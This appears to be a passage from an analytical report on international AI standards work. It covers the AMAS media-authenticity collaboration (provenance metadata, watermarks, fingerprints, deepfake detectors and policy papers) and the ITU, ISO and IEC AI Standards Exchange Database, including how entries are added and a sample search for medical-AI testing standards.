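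The watermark has a better chance of surviving. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, said at the 2024 workshop that its watermark could withstand moderate cropping, compression, rotation and noise. The journalist could use a watermark to learn that an AI tool had changed the picture, or to find the stored history, but would need the right decoder. Heavy editing may also destroy the mark.

The fingerprint does not depend on data stored inside the file. The journalist's software recalculates it and looks for a match in the database, which can recover the lost history. This works only if someone stored the fingerprint and the picture has not changed too much since.

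Of these methods, only a detector needs no support from the camera or the editor. It looks for traces such as blurred edges or inconsistent noise and, in video, unnatural blinking or skin without the colour changes a pulse causes. It can estimate whether AI altered the flood picture but cannot recover what the original showed. Compression by the platform may hide the traces, and a new AI model may leave different ones.

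Even an accurate detector can cause many false alarms. Suppose one picture in 100 is fake and a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both real and fake pictures. Among 10,000 pictures, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about one flagged picture in six would be fake, and the false alarms would add to the problem Gregory described, where people dismiss genuine material.

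ITU concludes that signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints are too fragile on their own but form a robust system together. That holds when the people who make and edit an image use these tools. In the best case, a journalist can follow the watermark or fingerprint to the image's stored history and learn that a real camera took the picture and that AI changed it later. If a forger uses software without any of these features, the journalist has only a deepfake detector to rely on.

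### Privacy and adoption

The history that helps the journalist could also endanger the photographer, because a record of the time, the device and perhaps a name might lead the police to someone who filmed them. Gregory argued that how a piece of content was made, and in what context, may matter more than who made it, and said that identifying creators raises privacy and data protection questions.

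The C2PA side replies that the specification is meant to meet privacy requirements and help uphold human rights, and that people can combine provenance records in ways that protect privacy. WITNESS takes part in C2PA's work, which makes the reply somewhat more credible. But even a carefully designed file format does not determine who can demand the data. The workshop's conclusions included a request that companies make it possible to identify people who post malicious content, and a system that can do this could identify other people too.

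Weak adoption is the more immediate problem. ITU acknowledged in 2024 that Content Credentials need to be "everywhere", on all devices and platforms, and that people have to know about them. The technical paper proposed education, advocacy and pilot projects. These may help, but the flood picture lost its history because of one platform's upload process, which public education does not change. A commitment from the large platforms, or a law that binds them, would do more.

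### The policy paper and the duty to label

Buttle and Parokkil (2025), in *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards*, wrote for regulators, with ISO leading the work. According to ITU, they drew on regulation and practice in 60 countries. Their scheme has three parts:

1. **Prevention** covers labels, watermarks, provenance tools, risk assessments and public education.
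2. **Detection** covers tools for finding manipulated content, along with data protection and random checks by people.
3. **Response** covers penalties, explanations of decisions made by AI systems, procedures for disputing a decision, and bans on platforms that frequently host infringing content.

Similar schemes exist in privacy and cybersecurity, so regulators should find this one familiar. The paper also has a matrix for deciding what to regulate, whether the rules should be voluntary or mandatory, and how far they should go.

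The paper recommends that regulators take part in standards work, use international standards when they try out new rules in controlled settings, and consider privacy and bias. It also suggests a certification scheme for media authentication, including tests. This is the most useful recommendation, because it would let a buyer know that someone had checked a camera's or an editor's claims. Platform bans are the most drastic option and hard to reconcile with the freedom of expression that, according to Sala, the paper also aims to protect.

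Buttle and Parokkil define misinformation as false but not meant to harm, disinformation as deliberately false, and malinformation as true but used out of context to cause harm. All the technical methods here have limited use against malinformation. An unedited flood picture with a false caption would pass the signature check and should pass the detector, although the recorded date might show that the caption is false.

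Some governments already required labels when AMAS began. According to ITU's 2024 summary, the EU AI Act requires developers and users of deepfake technology to disclose that content is AI-generated. SenseTime presented its watermark as a way to comply with China's labelling policy. Where a law requires a label, a standard can specify what the label contains and how software reads it.

### The 2026 papers and the young researchers

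In July 2026 AMAS published a second policy paper and an update to its technical paper. The new policy paper covers generative AI laws in different regions and where they are beginning to converge. The emphasis has moved from advising governments on how to regulate to tracking what they have done. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala says the technical update strengthens the basis for interoperability, but does not list the standards added or revised.

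Sala also wants laws on AI and deepfakes to formally make media literacy a central element. In the 2025 policy paper, public education was one of several preventive measures. The new emphasis is in some tension with Leurent's point in 2024 that the burden should not fall on consumers. Sala answers that media literacy complements labels, watermarks and provenance tools, and that it supports free expression better than relying on takedowns alone. That is fair as long as the other measures are in place, since without them users have to judge what is authentic on their own.

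AMAS also runs a one-year Young Researcher Associate Programme for university researchers. Sala, in *From deepfakes to digital trust*, describes the three projects they were due to present at the summit on 9 July 2026:

- STOP&SCAN teaches people to pause, to check a message's source, content and alignment, and to reflect before acting. It comes with a website and a comic series.
- AMITO lets people forward a suspicious picture or video on Telegram or WhatsApp. It examines provenance data, metadata, signs of manipulation and public evidence, and then explains its findings and their uncertainty in plain language.
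- Policy-as-Code is a map that shows whether each country's rules on AI content are in force, in draft, voluntary or missing. The team also plans a machine-readable "compliance passport", built on C2PA, that would accompany a file across borders.

AMITO explains its findings, which is better than giving a plain verdict of real or fake because detectors can often be wrong. Sala gives no accuracy figures, though, and messaging apps often compress pictures and remove metadata, which would leave AMITO with less to examine. If a platform stripped the compliance passport, the same problem would arise as with the flood picture's history.

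### What can be traced to AMAS

AMITO is a usable product that clearly came from AMAS, although young researchers made it, not ISO, IEC or ITU themselves. On the scale for summit outputs, AMAS has gone from a working group to guidance papers and a first shared tool.

Neither Sala nor ITU credits AMAS with a standard or a law. The best-known specifications in its technical paper were in development before AMAS existed. The heads of C2PA and the JPEG committee presented theirs at the 2024 workshop. So did a co-chair of the IETF group on SCITT, a framework for keeping provenance records in independent logs so that nobody can secretly delete or backdate them. JPEG Trust was already due for publication in 2024, and its first part came out in 2025 as an ISO/IEC standard.

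H.VADS, ITU's draft on assessing video detection services, is the standard that AMAS is most likely to have influenced. It resembles what Li, now a vice-chair of AMAS, proposed at the workshop. But Li was already suggesting work for ITU before AMAS existed, and the ITU study group responsible for the draft could have taken up the idea without AMAS.

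## Building and using a shared catalogue of AI standards

AMAS mapped the standards for one problem, while the AI Standards Exchange Database, which ITU, ISO and IEC launched at the 2025 summit, is meant to cover all of AI. It is a public website where a company or regulator can search AI standards from several organisations at once. By June 2026 it had more than 870 entries.

### From a UN recommendation to a website

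The idea came from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. In its final report, which the United Nations published in September 2024, the body recommended an "AI standards exchange" with three tasks:

- keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems
- debate and evaluate the standards and the processes for creating them
- identify gaps where new standards are needed

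The advisory body counted 117 AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE by mid-2024, up from three in 2018. It found that terms such as fairness, safety and transparency had no agreed definitions, and that few agreed standards dealt with AI's energy use. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, had told it that inconsistent standards raised their costs. It therefore wanted a "clearing house" that would work with existing efforts such as the UK's AI Standards Hub, rather than more standards written by the UN.

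World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month. ITU credits paragraphs 58 to 60 of the Compact with proposing the exchange, but none of them mentions an exchange, a register or a database. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the Compact's paragraphs on AI. Paragraph 58 calls on standards organisations to collaborate on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Paragraph 59 covers linguistic and cultural diversity, and paragraph 60 covers training and access to resources. Paragraph 56 does commit governments to two other things the advisory body wanted, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

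A more direct request came in October 2024 in New Delhi, where ITU was holding the assembly that sets its standards work for the next four years. According to ITU's *The 5th Global Standards Symposium*, a forum there invited ITU to work with other organisations on "a standards repository for AI systems and their methods of evaluation", and invited ITU, ISO and IEC to hold an AI standards summit every year. At the first International AI Standards Summit, held in New Delhi that same week, the World Standards Cooperation proposed creating a database by 2025. On 18 October, ITU (2024) announced that it was developing one with ISO and IEC. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) reports that the three organisations had announced the 2025 summit in Seoul a few days earlier and presented it as a response to the UN's call.

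The database went live in Geneva on 11 July 2025, about nine months after the proposal. Much of this speed is probably because a catalogue does not need a ballot of national bodies. ITU built the database and leads it under the World Standards Cooperation, with IEEE, the IETF and the AI Standards Hub as partners.

The catalogue covers part of the advisory body's first task, since it lists standards but does not settle definitions. The summits in New Delhi and Seoul gave standards bodies a place to debate. A good catalogue should also make gaps easier to see. Nobody appears to have taken on evaluating the standards.

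### How a standard gets into the catalogue

Each participating organisation names a "focal point", a person who collects details from its technical groups and enters them in the database. ITU gives focal points direct access so that they can keep their records up to date, according to the launch FAQ quoted by Price (2025) in *Research Tools*. Organisations that want to join apply through an online form.

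A record has three groups of metadata, or descriptive details:

1. **General information:** the title, the organisation and technical group, an abstract, the type of publication, its date and status, and a link.
2. **AI use:** the industry, the application area, any use cases, and the "human-AI activity", which means the human activity that the AI system automates.
3. **Other attributes:** for example, whether there is open-source code and where to find it.

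The catalogue contains seven types of publication: international standards, national standards, technical reports, technical specifications, technical papers, guides and "other publications". It includes drafts as well as standards in force. Users can search by keyword and then narrow the results with filters.

The database links to the documents instead of storing them. Each link leads to a page where the reader can download the text or find out how to get it, which sometimes means buying it. A small company may therefore find a promising standard in minutes but have to pay before it can tell whether the standard fits its product.

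It makes sense for each organisation to describe its own work, because its staff know the documents best. But a long list also makes an organisation look active in AI, so someone should check the entries. The coordination committee that ITU promised at the launch could do this. According to ITU, the committee would consist of representatives of the contributing standards bodies and would oversee the database's governance, updates and required metadata. The advisory body had also wanted technology companies and civil society in its exchange.

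It is unclear whether the committee exists. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, the catalogue's page, did not mention it in June 2026, and no membership list or meeting record seems to be public, though the committee may meet in private.

The training section is a little further along. At the launch, Jamoussi promised it for 2026, and a briefing that year from AI for Good, the ITU programme behind the summit, still listed it as coming. By June the catalogue's page listed it as one of three components, alongside the standards and a news section, and described it as offering courses from different standards bodies and providers, but did not name any courses.

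### Growth since the launch

| Date | Entries | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 700 | ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE, IETF |
| By June 2026 | More than 870 | The same five and ETSI |
| July 2026 | No new total | The same six and TTA |

After the 2026 summit, Onoe named the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) as contributors but gave no new total. ITU does not seem to have published a later total.

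The catalogue grew by about 170 entries, or roughly a quarter, in its first year. Some of these may be older ETSI documents added when ETSI joined, so the increase does not measure the number of new AI standards produced worldwide.

### A search for ways to test medical AI

Suppose a small company has software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and wants to know which standards cover testing it. It would choose health as the industry, then the human activity the software automates, which is diagnosis or something close to it. Jamoussi ran a similar search for AI in health on stage at the launch. He pointed to the filter for international standards and found three standards from IEEE.

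That filter could cause the company to miss relevant work. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, has been working on ISO/IEC 18988, which deals with AI in health informatics. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a draft technical report. A search limited to international standards in force would exclude it because it is a technical report and was still a draft.

The health filter could also hide useful documents. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 is part of a series on software testing and covers AI-based systems in general, so it may not appear under health. The company should run a second search for "testing" with no industry selected. It should also check the type of each document it finds. The AI Standards Hub describes ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 as an International Standard, but the "TR" stands for technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements.

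Next, the company should follow each link to see whether the document is finished. For example, ITU has worked on requirements for AI software that counts as a medical device, under the working name H.AI-SaMD-Req. The record in StandICT.eu, an older European catalogue, is dated April 2021 and links to an entry in ITU's work programme. The company could not tell from that record alone whether ITU had since finished, renamed or dropped the text. ITU's database should be more up to date because the focal points can update the status themselves, but this depends on whether they do.

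Some of the most useful material for testing may be software rather than publications. For example, an ITU focus group on AI for health worked on a platform for assessing health algorithms from end to end and planned to make its components openly available. A database record can link to a code repository, but software released without a publication might have no record.

### What the company still does not know

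These searches might give the company a shortlist of five or six titles, but it would still have to find out which are any good. The fields that ITU has described include no rating or review, so a standard that dozens of countries voted for has the same kind of record as a guide by a small group. This is understandable, because ITU would find it awkward to grade its partners' work. The use-case field gives some idea of whether anyone has applied a standard, although the standard's publisher fills it in.

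ITU's description of the catalogue does not mention a field that shows where standards overlap. If an IEEE standard and an ISO standard both explain how to evaluate diagnostic software, the catalogue helps by listing them together, but a company still has to obtain both and compare them.

Legal status may matter most to a company that sells in Europe. Under EU product law, a product that meets a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI develop these standards at its request. Of these, only ETSI is a named contributor to the catalogue, and the fields ITU has described do not show whether a standard is harmonised. The X-ray company could fully comply with a respected ISO standard and still not get this presumption.

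A regulator could save time by checking the catalogue for existing standards before writing a rule, but the catalogue would not show which standards other countries have already made binding.

### Does a catalogue reduce duplication?

ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions* predicts that the database will help standards bodies coordinate their work. This is plausible because a committee about to propose a standard could search the catalogue, find that another organisation has a draft on the same subject, and join that project or choose a different one.

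Committees already had ways to find out about each other's work. ISO, IEC and ITU have a joint coordination group. ITU has a separate group for its AI work, and its *Terms of Reference for the Joint Coordination Activity on Artificial Intelligence (JCA-AI)* directs that group to seek cooperation with outside standards bodies. ITU also produced a roadmap in 2022 that covered its own study groups and SC 42, among others. AI Standards Hub's *Report of TWG AI* (2024) describes another earlier list, an open database that people from many standards bodies and universities built. Duplication persisted despite these groups and lists, so the lack of a list was probably not its main cause. Organisations also start overlapping projects because their members want a standard of their own, or want one sooner.

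The best evidence offered at the launch came from the UK. Gaskell said that feedback from users of the AI Standards Hub's own database showed that it increased awareness and understanding of AI standards. This is a good reason to build a catalogue, but it doesn't show that a catalogue reduces duplication, which depends on what committees do. Metzger was also cautious, calling the database a valuable step but adding that "it's just that".

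Several kinds of evidence would make the case stronger:

- A committee drops, merges or narrows a proposal and gives a search of the catalogue as the reason.
- Independent experts compare the texts in one field, such as medical AI, and find less overlap than they did two years earlier.
- More organisations adopt or refer to each other's standards in place of writing their own.

None of this seems to have been published so far. The coordination group already tracks the share of new proposals that interest more than one organisation, but this measure would be hard to interpret because a better catalogue could raise the share by helping organisations notice more overlaps.

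Two of the catalogue's contributors are considering a new forum for writing AI specifications. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* reports that ETSI, TTA and Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee have signed a letter of intent to explore a global alliance modelled on 3GPP, the partnership in which regional standards bodies jointly write the specifications for mobile networks. Such an alliance could duplicate work at ISO, IEC and ITU. But it could also prevent more duplication among its own members than any catalogue could, because they would write one text together.

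### Two catalogues of the same standards

The AI Standards Hub is a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. Its database was running before ITU's and includes many of the same publishers, such as ITU, IEEE and ETSI, so ITU's catalogue partly duplicates it despite being meant to reduce duplication. Jamoussi said ITU had talked with the Turing Institute to avoid this and to build on what already existed, and the Hub is an official partner. The Hub was still listing new European standards and drafts in 2026, so the two catalogues have not merged.

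ITU's catalogue and the AI Standards Hub have different strengths. ITU's catalogue gets its information from the organisations that write the standards, and sorts it by the human activity that AI takes over. The Hub lets users follow and discuss individual standards, which is closer to the debate that the UN's advisory body wanted. Few people seem to use this feature, though. Several of the Hub's records for IEEE standards show no replies or followers.

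### What 870 entries measure

The number of entries shows how much material a user can search in one place, but it is a much weaker guide to how many AI standards exist, because organisations count them differently. McCabe said in May 2024 that IEEE had about 150 AI standards, while IEEE (2025) reported "over 100" in its portfolio in the new database. The UN's advisory body found 117 standards from four organisations a year before the database opened with over 700 entries. Most of that gap is probably because the database counts drafts, reports and guides as well as adopted standards.

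The term "AI" is also loosely defined. The AI Standards Hub lists an ITU document on saving energy in 5G base stations that discusses AI as one technique among others. A strict catalogue would leave it out, but a network engineer might find it useful.

The total can also include the same text more than once. A joint AI standard could have two entries if, like H.265, it has two numbers. National standards could add more copies, since countries often adopt international standards as their own.

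SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Together they would make up only about a tenth of the catalogue, but they include the vocabulary and the management standard that many other AI standards can build on. ITU counted 120 published AI standards and 130 in development in March 2025.

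The database's 870 entries leave out important work. C2PA, whose format for signed picture histories is central to the AMAS map, is not among the contributors Onoe named. A newsroom that searched only the database for deepfake standards could miss the specification it was most likely to need.
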